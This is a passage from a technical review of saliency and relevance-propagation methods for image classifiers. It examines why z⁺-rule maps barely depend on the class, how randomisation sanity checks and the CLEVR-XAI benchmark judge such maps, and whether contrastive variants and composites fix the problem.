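A 1×1 convolution combines the channels at each location separately. Neurons at different locations therefore share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles, a case the theorem excludes. Convergence happens only within each location, where the mix of channels becomes fixed. The class can still determine how much relevance each location receives.

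Larger kernels overlap, so relevance from distant locations gradually mixes, though more slowly than in fully connected layers. In the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, the image has shrunk to a 7 × 7 grid, and a few 3 × 3 convolutions connect most of it. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence there across the whole image. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, and applying the z⁺-rule in them can make the distribution of relevance over the image converge before it reaches the convolutional layers. Composites that use other rules in those top layers therefore change the result.

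The evidence that PatternAttribution converges is empirical, because its shares, w_ij a_ij, can be negative and the cone argument therefore does not apply. Sixt and colleagues did explain why a related method, PatternNet, converges. PatternNet passes relevance down through the signal directions a alone, and each direction is the weight vector multiplied by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeating that multiplication is a standard way to find the direction in which the inputs vary most, and even a single step pulls all the vectors towards it.

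They confirmed this with singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. If the first is much larger than the second, the matrix pushes most vectors towards one direction. For almost all layers of VGG-16, the first singular value of the signal matrix was more than six times the second.

This argument fails for PatternAttribution because it multiplies the signal directions by the weights. Sixt and colleagues found that the first singular value still stood out more than it did for the weights alone, but they had only one set of signal directions, and they cut the 3×3 kernels into 1×1 slices for this comparison. In the convergence test, PatternAttribution approached a single direction more slowly than the z⁺-rule but still exponentially. It probably has the same problem on networks like VGG-16, but there is no proof that it must.

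### Why the maps can still look sharp

Rank-1 convergence explains why two maps agree, but it does not predict what they look like. Many of these maps show crisp outlines of the photographed object, which makes them look like good explanations. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives one cause for both the sharpness of the maps and their insensitivity to the class. It shows that Guided Backpropagation, the z⁺-rule and several other methods can all be written as a gradient calculation with a filter that removes negative terms. Such a filter tends to align the result with the input.

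The effect is easiest to see in Guided Backpropagation on a network with one hidden layer and random weights:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_j · x)

The vector w_j contains the weights into hidden neuron j, and v_j is the weight from that neuron to the class score. The gradient is the sum of v_j w_j over the active neurons. A neuron is active only if w_j · x is positive, so every active neuron's weight vector points at least slightly towards x.

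In the ordinary gradient, about half of the v_j are negative, so the components along x cancel on average. The filter removes the neurons with negative v_j. The remaining components along x add up, while the components in other directions largely average out. The map is therefore roughly proportional to x, and it looks sharp because it resembles the image. A different class has different weights v_j, but they produce another average of vectors that point towards x, so the map hardly changes.

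The averaging needs many neurons. If all the weights are independent and normally distributed, the expected cosine similarity between the map and the input is about 0.7 with ten hidden neurons per input and about 0.95 with a hundred. Zheng and colleagues prove the alignment for a random network with one hidden layer and extend the result to several layers under further assumptions.

The z⁺-rule removes negative weights, and its last step multiplies the result by the input. If the backward pass gave every pixel the same value, that multiplication alone would reproduce the image.

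The rank-1 theorem holds for trained weights but requires a chain of non-negative matrices. It does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, because setting negative values to zero during the backward pass is not a matrix multiplication. The alignment theory applies to that method and requires only one hidden layer, but its theorems assume random weights.

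## Do randomisation and ground-truth tests confirm that later layers are ignored?

Explaining a different class changes only the relevance at the output. A more drastic test replaces the weights of the later layers with random numbers. The classifier then stops working, and any map that depends on what those layers had learned should change.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no trained weights remained. They compared each new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others trained. They tested Inception V3, in 17 steps, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

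Randomising layers changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical for the early layers. In their own run, however, the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

The result for gradient × input, and therefore for LRP-0, depends on whether the comparison uses signed or absolute scores. On Inception V3, the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute scores remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several randomisation steps. This happens because the gradient is multiplied by the input x. If the gradient is u before randomisation and v after it, the two maps are x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v.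 When u and v are unrelated, the signs agree only by chance, but a black pixel scores zero in both maps and a bright one tends to get a large absolute score in both.

Random filters can also produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby neurons are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active neurons is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the image changes, so the map shows the edges even though the filter is untrained. Some of the maps they tested looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

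### The z⁺-rule under top-down randomisation

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on several LRP rules, again using VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the z⁺-rule and the other converging rules, the structural similarity to the original map stayed close to 1 even when randomisation reached down into the convolutional layers, while the LRP-0 and DeepLIFT maps changed.

Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z⁺ map. The rule starts from the logit and keeps its sign through every layer, so if the random weights make the logit negative, every score becomes negative. Because this reversal does not change which inputs stand out, Sixt and colleagues compared each new map with both the original and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. The reversals are consistent with rank-1 convergence, under which the later layers can only rescale the map or flip its sign.

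*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 systematic review, describes sensitivity to the parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Passing the randomisation test is therefore only weak evidence for LRP-0, while failing it looks like a serious problem for the z⁺-rule. The review also recommends several random draws, since two maps can be similar by accident.

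### How noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to invent LRP, disputed the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began by showing that it conflicts with another kind of evaluation. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they took the 30 highest-ranked regions in each map and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy. With ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, replacing the regions ranked highest by several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation lowered the class probability much faster than replacing those ranked highest by the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which the randomisation test favours.

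Part of the explanation lies in the similarity score. For two patches A and B at the same place in two maps, the structural similarity index is

(2μ_A μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) · (2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

where μ_A and μ_B are the means of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² their variances, σ_AB their covariance, and C1 and C2 small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that if the means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. The minimum is then at most

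C2 / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

which is close to zero unless both patches are almost uniform. Uncorrelated noise has zero covariance, so a map of pure noise gets the best possible result. The theorem needs its assumption, because a slightly negative covariance of −C2/2 would bring the score to exactly zero. Even without the assumption, however, noise comes very close to the minimum.

Noise in part of a map's signal also lowers the similarity score, making the method look more sensitive to randomisation than it is. Suppose a method produces the same pattern, with variance 1, before and after randomisation, and adds fresh noise of variance 1 each time. Each map then has variance 2, and the covariance between them is 1. With equal means and negligible constants, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Without the noise it would be 1, although the pattern ignores the randomised layers in both cases.

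Binder and colleagues proved similar results for the rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps, so these measures have the same weakness. The mean squared difference equals 2 when two maps are uncorrelated and have means near zero. The gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 in their tests, which suggests that much of these methods' success in the randomisation test is due to noise.

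This noise comes from the weights, so a map that contains it does depend on the parameters. But the score cannot distinguish a change in the noise from a change that reflects what the network has learned, so LRP-0's low similarity is weak evidence about its quality. The theorem does not explain why the z⁺-rule's similarity is near 1, though, because a smooth map that followed the later layers would also have changed.

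### What survives when the upper layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. In a network f(x) = g(φ(x)), let φ be the lower, trained layers and g the upper layers that the test randomises. If φ does not depend on an input, neither does f, whatever g is, so that input should score zero before and after randomisation.

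They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the first twelve layers and drawing random weights for the rest, five times. The relevance maps still marked the features of a face, the outline of a fish, and a golf ball and flagstick, while a lake surface, skin and grass remained irrelevant. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which involves no later layers, showed a related pattern. They computed the relevance maps with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01, so the example is evidence about a composite of rules and not about the z⁺-rule applied throughout.

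Their second theorem concerns strong activations. Take one neuron with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Divide its inputs into a strong group X_L and a weak group X_S, such that every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

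1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(|X_S| / |X_L|))

where |X_S| and |X_L| are the numbers of inputs in the groups. For K = 5 and groups of equal size, this is 6%. Strong activations therefore usually keep dominating the sum, even though the new weights have nothing to do with the task. If the weak inputs are 25 times as numerous, the bound rises to 25%. Using activations from the three networks in their occlusion test, Binder and colleagues estimated that such reversals are rare in practice.

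The theorem concerns a single neuron and the size of contributions. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a strong activation that supported the class before randomisation may count against it afterwards. A faithful map should then highlight the same place, but often with the opposite sign. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch is worst when the test uses absolute scores.

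The z⁺-rule hides these changes of sign because it uses only the positive parts of the weights. If relevance arrives from many neurons with random weights, those positive parts average to about the same value for each input, and input i receives roughly a_i / Σ_k a_k of the total. The map below a wide random layer is therefore close to a map of the activations, whichever output is being explained. Large activations thus help to explain why the z⁺ map changes little when layers are randomised, but the map still doesn't show which inputs raise the network's output and which lower it.

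### Skip connections

In residual networks, a skip connection carries the signal around a block of layers and adds it to the block's output. If the layers above are approximately linear, the network's output is

f(x) ≈ A(x, θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the block's weights, A is the part that passes through the block, and B is the part that goes around it. Randomising θ leaves B alone. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34 and plotted the logits of all 1,000 classes before and after. The two sets were clearly correlated, so the network had kept much of its behaviour. The LRP map also changed little overall. The portion that came through the block changed a lot, but the larger portion from the skip connection stayed almost the same.

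This is their most convincing case because they checked that the output was preserved as well as the map. A result in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) may have a similar cause. Randomising any one of three layers gave maps with rank correlations of about 0.1 with the original, but randomising a fourth layer gave a correlation of 0.92. Distance Explainer uses only the network's outputs for masked inputs, so those outputs presumably changed little when the fourth layer was randomised.

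Binder and colleagues suggest improving the test by counting only inputs to which the lower layers respond, or by leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but they consider both changes hard to define for networks in general. They recommend using the existing test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. In the milder abstract of the published version, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn against overinterpreting the test as a "primary criterion" for choosing a method.

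### Which objections apply to the class comparison?

These arguments weaken rankings based on the randomisation test much more than they do the finding that z⁺ maps barely depend on the class. Comparing maps for two classes of the same trained network involves no random weights, so no behaviour can be left over from incomplete randomisation.

The argument about unresponsive inputs applies here too, because both classes share the lower layers. It justifies some similarity between their relevance maps, but not near-identical relevance on the inputs the network responds to. Skip connections cannot be the cause, because VGG-16 has none. The three-neuron network in the previous section responds to every input, yet the z⁺-rule still marked one input as evidence for a class when it was evidence against that class.

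The occlusion results do not settle whether later layers are ignored, because a map can do well on photographs with one main object without depending on the class, as noted earlier. Binder and colleagues also note that the partly blurred pictures are implausible inputs.

Testing on images with several objects gives a map more chances to be wrong. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave different maps for a random network. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed a version of the test that it had failed on ordinary photographs. However, the two networks learned different tasks, so their lower layers probably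 differ too, and a map that depended only on those layers could also pass.

### A benchmark in which the question picks the object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used a single trained network and specified the relevant object with a question. Their benchmark, described in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, contains 10,000 pictures, each showing three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends on one object, whose exact pixels are known because the scene is computer-generated. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 complex ones.

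The model was a relation network, which is designed to answer questions about how objects relate to each other. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues computed a relevance map for the predicted answer and measured what share of the map's total relevance lay on the target object. They also took as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and counted how many lay on it.

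| Method | Share of the map's total on the target | Share of top-ranked pixels on the target |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule, with a rule for bounded inputs in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The best LRP setting put 0.96 of the map's total on objects of any kind, including only about 0.11 on the wrong objects. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers made the results slightly worse or left them unchanged, and using it in every layer gave very poor results.

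Some details of the scoring affect the size of these gaps. Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the same simple questions that the table reports. They also chose the best way to combine the three colour channels, which for the first column was a sum of squares. Squaring favours strong scores. If the target has a score of 3 and the background 1, squaring raises the target's share from 75% to 90%. The second column avoids this problem, and the same method scores best there. The grey background's non-zero pixel values also put Gradient × input at a disadvantage, and Arras and colleagues expect that centring the data would have helped it. For targets larger than 1,000 pixels, the target's share of the total rose to 0.77 for Gradient × input, compared with 0.91 for LRP.

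The methods rank here in nearly the reverse of the order expected from the randomisation test. Grad-CAM passes that test but comes last here, while Guided Backpropagation fails it but does fairly well. Arras and colleagues concluded that the test is too far removed from the prediction being explained. In reply to Sixt and colleagues, they said that convergence might dominate in the "asymptotic case" of a very deep network, but that it did not harm the maps in their 12-layer network.

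Blaming network depth is a weak defence of layer-wise relevance propagation, because the z⁺-rule converged almost completely even on the six-layer network for CIFAR-10. Arras and colleagues argue more convincingly that image classifiers process a picture in the same way for every class until the last layer, so similar maps for different classes are unsurprising. In a relation network, the question influences the processing much earlier.

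### Changing the question and changing the answer

The benchmark's masks depend on the question but not on the answer. A map for a wrong answer would score as well as a map for the right one if both marked the same object, so the scores in the table cannot show whether the map depends on the answer.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) tested whether later layers are ignored in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They trained their own relation network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original's 93.3%. They then compared 1,000 z⁺ maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with maps for a different question about the same picture.

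Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference. Most pixels changed little in either comparison, as expected when objects cover a small part of the picture. But with maps scaled from 0 to 1, about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range when the question changed than when the answer changed.

The network's architecture explains the difference. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into an 8 × 8 grid of locations, each with 24 features. The network forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of locations and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. Four fully connected layers process each pair, the network adds up the results, and three more layers turn the sum into an answer.

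The question is therefore part of the forward pass and changes the activations in the layers that process the pairs. The z⁺-rule computes its shares from those activations. Because the convolutional layers and the question summary are trained together, a location that matches the question tends to produce stronger activations and receive more relevance. The answer only determines where the relevance starts, so it has no such influence.

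A network with two locations shows the effect. Let x1 = 1 stand for a red object at the first location and x2 = 1 for a blue one at the second. The question is (q1, q2) = (1, 0) if it is about the red object and (0, 1) if it is about the blue one. The hidden neurons and the scores for two answers are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + q1 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + q2 − 1)

y_A = 2h1 + h2

y_B = h1 + 2h2

When the question is about the red object, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. All the relevance goes to h1 for either answer, and the z⁺-rule splits it equally between x1 and q1. The picture's part of the map is (1, 0) for answer A and (0.5, 0) for answer B, which look the same after scaling. When the question is about the blue object, the scaled map is (0, 1) for both answers.

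The retest thus confirms that the z⁺ map hardly depends on which answer is explained, even in the setting where the rule scored best. It does not confirm Sixt and Landgraf's broader claim that the map is independent of the network's deeper layers. The convolutional features are the same for every question, so the question can change the map only through later layers. Those layers affect the map through their activations, while the relevance that starts at the output loses its influence as it propagates backward.

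The comparison would be stronger if it included LRP-0 maps for the same answers alongside the z⁺-rule maps, because without them it is hard to tell how much change to expect. "Cube" and "sphere" both describe the same object, so even a map that responds to the answer might mark the same pixels and differ mainly in sign.

Sixt and Landgraf warn that retraining only the final layers for a new task would leave the z⁺ map unchanged, so the map could not explain the new model. They did not run that experiment, but the two-location network behaves this way. Exchanging the weights of y_A and y_B reverses which answer scores higher but leaves both scaled maps unchanged.

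## Which changes to the rules make the map depend on the class?

Contrastive methods keep the z⁺-rule in most layers but subtract the relevance that a class shares with its competitors. Composites replace the z⁺-rule with LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the upper layers. Both help locate the right object among several, but neither stops convergence in the layers that still use the z⁺-rule.

### Subtracting the map of the other classes

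Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed z⁺ maps for the top three classes of each image and for ten other classes taken together. The maps were almost identical. Their remedy, Contrastive LRP, computes a second map for the opposite of the target class, such as "not zebra", and keeps the positive part of the difference:

R_contrastive = max(0, R_target − R_opposite)

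Contrastive LRP (CLRP) subtracts a map for the opposite of the target class from the target's own map, and it defines the opposite in two ways. CLRP1 spreads the target's logit S evenly over all other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 starts from the target class but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer. The target's map and its opposite start with the same total, so the subtraction cancels the part they share. CLRP1 needs only one backward pass, which starts with S at the target and −S/(N − 1) at each of the other N − 1 classes.

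In the two-neuron network from the section on converging maps, each layer shrinks the difference between the two classes by a factor of 0.3. The subtraction recovers this difference.

| Layers passed | z⁺ map for class 1 | Class 1 minus class 2 | Difference, clipped and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.3) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.0024, −0.0024) | (1, 0) |
| 10 | (0.429, 0.571) | (0.000006, −0.000006) | (1, 0) |

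The scaled map looks the same at every depth, so a reader cannot tell whether the classes differ by 0.3 or by six millionths. It can still show correctly which class an input favours. If the network's weights equal the shares, the class scores after five layers differ by 0.0024(x1 − x2), so x1 does favour class 1. But scaling enlarges errors by the same factor as the difference. After 14 layers the difference is about 0.00000005, roughly the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Subtracting before the backward pass, as the one-pass version does, avoids this rounding error.

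With more than two neurons per layer, the differences themselves can converge. Suppose every layer has the z⁺ matrix

Z = [[0.65, 0.05, 0.3], [0.05, 0.65, 0.3], [0.3, 0.3, 0.4]]

and the contrastive starting relevance is (1, −0.2, −0.8) for class A and (0.6, −1, 0.4) for class B. These vectors are about 72° apart. After three layers they have become (0.130, −0.129, −0.001) and (0.173, −0.173, 0.000), and both look like (1, −1, 0) after scaling. The layers shrink a difference between the first two neurons by 0.6 and a difference between those two and the third by 0.1, so only the first kind survives. Subtraction removes the pattern that all classes share, but the next most persistent pattern can take its place.

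Sixt and colleagues therefore concluded that Contrastive LRP leaves the underlying problem unsolved. They compared its output to their nearly empty difference map for the Persian cat and the spaniel. They also disagreed with Gu and colleagues, who attributed the problem to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers selecting the same active neurons whatever the class. LRP-0 passes relevance through the same active neurons, yet its maps change with the class.

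Even so, the small difference contains usable information. Gu and colleagues found that plain LRP marked both animals in photographs of zebras and elephants together, whichever class was being explained, while Contrastive LRP marked only the animal of that class. They then covered a 9 × 9 patch around the most relevant pixel in each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the activation for the true class fell.

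| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP (mostly z⁺-rule) | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain is clear on AlexNet, an older and shallower network, but small on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation, which hardly responds to the class, did best on VGG-16, so this test is a poor measure of class sensitivity. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that Contrastive LRP still gives similar maps for similar classes, which limits its use for explaining, for example, why a network chose one breed of dog over another.

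### Reversing the weights of the last layer

CLRP2 borrows its reversed weights from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), who proposed contrastive Excitation Backprop in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Excitation Backprop is the z⁺-rule, interpreted as a random walk from the output down to the input. The contrastive version changes only the last layer:

R = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_(n−1) (Z_n − N_n) v

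Here v selects the class, Z_n holds the ordinary z⁺ shares of the last layer, and N_n holds the shares after reversing the signs of that layer's weights. If three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the class score, their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 in Z_n, and 0, 0 and 1 in N_n. The next layer down therefore starts from (0.75, 0.25, −1). The neuron that lowers the score has negative relevance instead of the zero it would get from the z⁺-rule alone. The z⁺-rule applies from there on, and the final map keeps only positive scores.

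Zhang and colleagues tested the method in the pointing game. Their difficult subset contained only images in which the target covered less than a quarter of the picture and another category was present. On this subset, the contrast raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points in all four comparisons.

| Network and dataset | Excitation Backprop | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Pascal VOC 2007 | 55.1% | 66.8% |
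| GoogLeNet, Pascal VOC 2007 | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| VGG-16, COCO | 32.5% | 44.2% |
| GoogLeNet, COCO | 37.1% | 48.3% |

This is much stronger evidence of class sensitivity than the patch test, because a map that always marked the most prominent object would often miss the target. However, the evidence concerns only location, because Zhang and colleagues stopped the backward pass at an intermediate layer. Their maps do not show whether pixel-level detail depends on the class.

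Accuracy depended heavily on the normalisation in each layer. Without it, accuracy on GoogLeNet's difficult VOC images fell from 72.3% to 41.6%. Scaling the two finished maps to equal totals before subtracting raised it only to 58.1%. If one side of the subtraction has a larger total, it can dominate the difference.

Adding the contrast raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0% when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph, because the contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of the object. The plain version is better for locating the whole object.

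Sixt and colleagues accept that the method increases class sensitivity but point out that the z⁺-rule still converges below the last layer. They expect a network with more fully connected layers to again produce nearly the same map for every class.

### Weighting competitors by their probability

CLRP1 penalises all competitors equally. If VGG-16 is deciding between a zebra and an elephant, the elephant receives 1/999 of the penalty, as does every class that has nothing to do with the picture. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, start instead from the derivative of the target's probability p_t with respect to each logit:

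R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) for the target

R_n = −p_t p_n for every other class n

These values also sum to zero, but the penalty now goes mainly to the other classes with high probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.6 for "zebra", 0.3 for "elephant" and 0.1 for all other classes together, the zebra starts with 0.24, the elephant with −0.18 and the rest with −0.06. The elephant's share of the penalty rises from 0.1% to 75%. Below the output, Softmax-Gradient LRP uses the z⁺-rule, except in the first layer, where it uses a rule for bounded inputs.

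In the most informative test, Iwana and colleagues explained the class that VGG-16 ranked second, which often belongs to a less prominent object, and then covered the most relevant point with patches of up to 9 × 9 pixels. At every patch size, covering the point picked by Softmax-Gradient LRP lowered the second class's probability more than covering the point picked by any other method. Covering plain LRP's top point raised that probability, which suggests that the point lay on the main object. For the true class, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, did slightly better than Softmax-Gradient LRP with patches of 5 × 5 pixels or larger.

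Softmax-Gradient LRP worked poorly when the target filled the whole image or only a small part of it. In one photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the competing classes outweighed the target. The formula also fails when the network is so certain that rounding makes p_t equal to 1, because the target then starts with zero relevance and clipping leaves a blank map.

A good reason to explain differences between classes is that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a map for one logit can change while the prediction does not. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) makes this argument for class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, and removes the ambiguity by contrasting two classes. Subtracting one class's map from the other's works exactly for LRP-0, because anything added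 to both logits cancels. It works only approximately for the z⁺-rule, which normalises each class's contributions separately. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports the general idea of starting from the probability and extends it to vision transformers, though with methods other than LRP.

### Evidence that subtraction cannot recover

Unlike DeepLIFT, the z⁺-rule misses inputs that help a class by suppressing a neuron that counts against it, and subtracting maps does not bring this evidence back. Consider a network with inputs x1 = x2 = 1:

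r = ReLU(x2)

q = ReLU(x2 − 0.5x1)

y_A = 2r − q

y_B = r

Class A scores 1.5 and class B scores 1. Without x1, q rises from 0.5 to 1 and both classes score 1, so x1 is the only reason A wins. Yet the z⁺-rule sends all the relevance of both r and q to x2. CLRP1, CLRP2, contrastive Excitation Backprop and Softmax-Gradient LRP then subtract one map on x2 from another of the same size, which leaves a blank map.

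LRP-0 gives the map (0.5, 1) for class A, which correctly credits x1. A composite with LRP-0 in the upper layer and the z⁺-rule in the lower layer gives (0, 1.5), because the upper layer assigns q a relevance of −0.5 and the lower layer passes all of it to x2. With LRP-γ (γ = 0.25) in the lower layer, the map is (0.33, 1.17), which restores two thirds of the relevance x1 has under LRP-0. Whether a composite recovers this kind of evidence depends on the rule in its lower layer.

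### Composites

In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019), Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues tested composites that used LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. In the first layer, some versions used a flat rule, which gives each of a neuron's inputs the same share of its relevance.

Their experiments measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell inside the box around the target object. They used about 10,000 Pascal VOC images with CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet, and 50,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16. Covering the object lowered the score more than covering the background, so it was reasonable to expect relevance on the object. In the table, small objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

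| Rules | VOC, all | VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, β = 1, flat first layer | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Same relevance for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

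The VOC results are indirect evidence of class sensitivity, because many of these images contain several labelled classes and the experiment computed a map for each class. If an image contains two objects of different classes that do not overlap, a map that ignores the class can place at most half of its relevance on the correct object, averaged over the two classes. On ImageNet, where each image has one labelled class, the composite with α = 1 did slightly worse overall than the z⁺-rule alone and better only on small objects.

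Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate class sensitivity with pairs of maps but do not score it. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the composites highlighted different animals for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog", while the z⁺-rule, Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution marked the same areas for both. They judged LRP-0 equally insensitive, although its maps do differ numerically between classes. Its noise probably makes the difference hard to see.

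One of their variants used the flat rule throughout the convolutional layers. The map became a coarse blur but still separated the cat from the dog. The flat rule adds no information about the class, so that information must have come from the upper layers.

This agrees with what Sixt and colleagues found when they measured convergence in composites with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, the relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers but began to converge at the first layer that used LRP-αβ. When they randomised the network's weights, the maps changed mainly in how strongly each region stood out, while the pattern inside each region stayed much the same.

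Suppose the convolutional layers have converged to a fixed split of relevance between two details in each region, (0.4, 0.6) for the cat and (0.2, 0.8) for the dog. If the upper layers assign the regions relevances of 3 and −1 for "cat", the map is (1.2, 1.8) on the cat and (−0.2, −0.8) on the dog. For "dog", with −1 and 2, it is (−0.4, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6). The signs correctly show which animal supports which class. But the second detail of the cat always gets 1.5 times as much relevance as the first, even if the network uses one to recognise cats and the other to rule out dogs. The map can therefore show which region contains the evidence, but not whether the network relied on the ears or the fur.

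On ResNet-50, even the regions are unreliable. LRP-0 can preserve the difference between classes only in the network's single fully connected layer, so LRP-αβ starts almost at the top, where relevance already mixes across the image. Sixt and colleagues found that the composites still converged across the whole image. They did not test composites with LRP-γ, which their theorem does not cover because the rule produces negative shares.

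### Recent tests

Gibaru and Nyiri tested another way of adding negative evidence in 2026. Their Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation adjusts the relevance on all connections together, whereas LRP divides it one neuron at a time. One version includes negative contributions as counter-evidence. On VGG-16, this version nearly matched the z⁺-rule in faithfulness but took 93 seconds per image, and only 2% of its relevance was negative. The rank correlation between its maps for the top two classes was still 1.00, so the negative relevance did not make the ranking of pixels depend on the class. They did not compare it with a composite.

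Most results for newer architectures concern localisation or other methods. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a two-player game and derives a variant of LRP-αβ from it. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the variant located objects better than all the methods it was compared with, but the CLEVR-XAI benchmark showed that good localisation does not establish class sensitivity. The framework can also be used to compare the routes relevance takes through a network. These routes differed between trained and randomised networks even where the heatmaps looked alike, so a heatmap may hide differences that are still present higher up in the backward pass.

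*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measured the class sensitivity of class activation maps on four convolutional architectures. The test compared the top 5% of pixels for each of the two most likely classes and checked whether their median overlap was below one half. Most of the established methods failed. The paper's own method, also called CASE, removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of commonly confused classes, and its maps consistently overlapped less.

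Williamson and colleagues also checked whether the subtraction left almost nothing, a check that contrastive LRP needs too. They divided the gradient's length after the subtraction by its length before it, and found no ratio below one millionth in 4,774 maps. That threshold is too lenient for LRP, because the difference in the two-neuron network would pass it even after ten layers, at about twelve millionths of the original map's length. Anyone who publishes a contrastive relevance map should therefore report this ratio, so that readers can see how much scaling has enlarged the difference.

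## Does Deep Taylor Decomposition justify the rules?

Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended their composites because those composites did well on test photographs. If the rules could be derived from a theory, it could show in advance which rule suits which layer. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to provide such a theory in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017), noting that LRP scored well in experiments but that its rules were mainly heuristic. Later papers have cited their theory as a reason to trust LRP.

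### Expanding relevance around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value there plus a slope times a distance for each input:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

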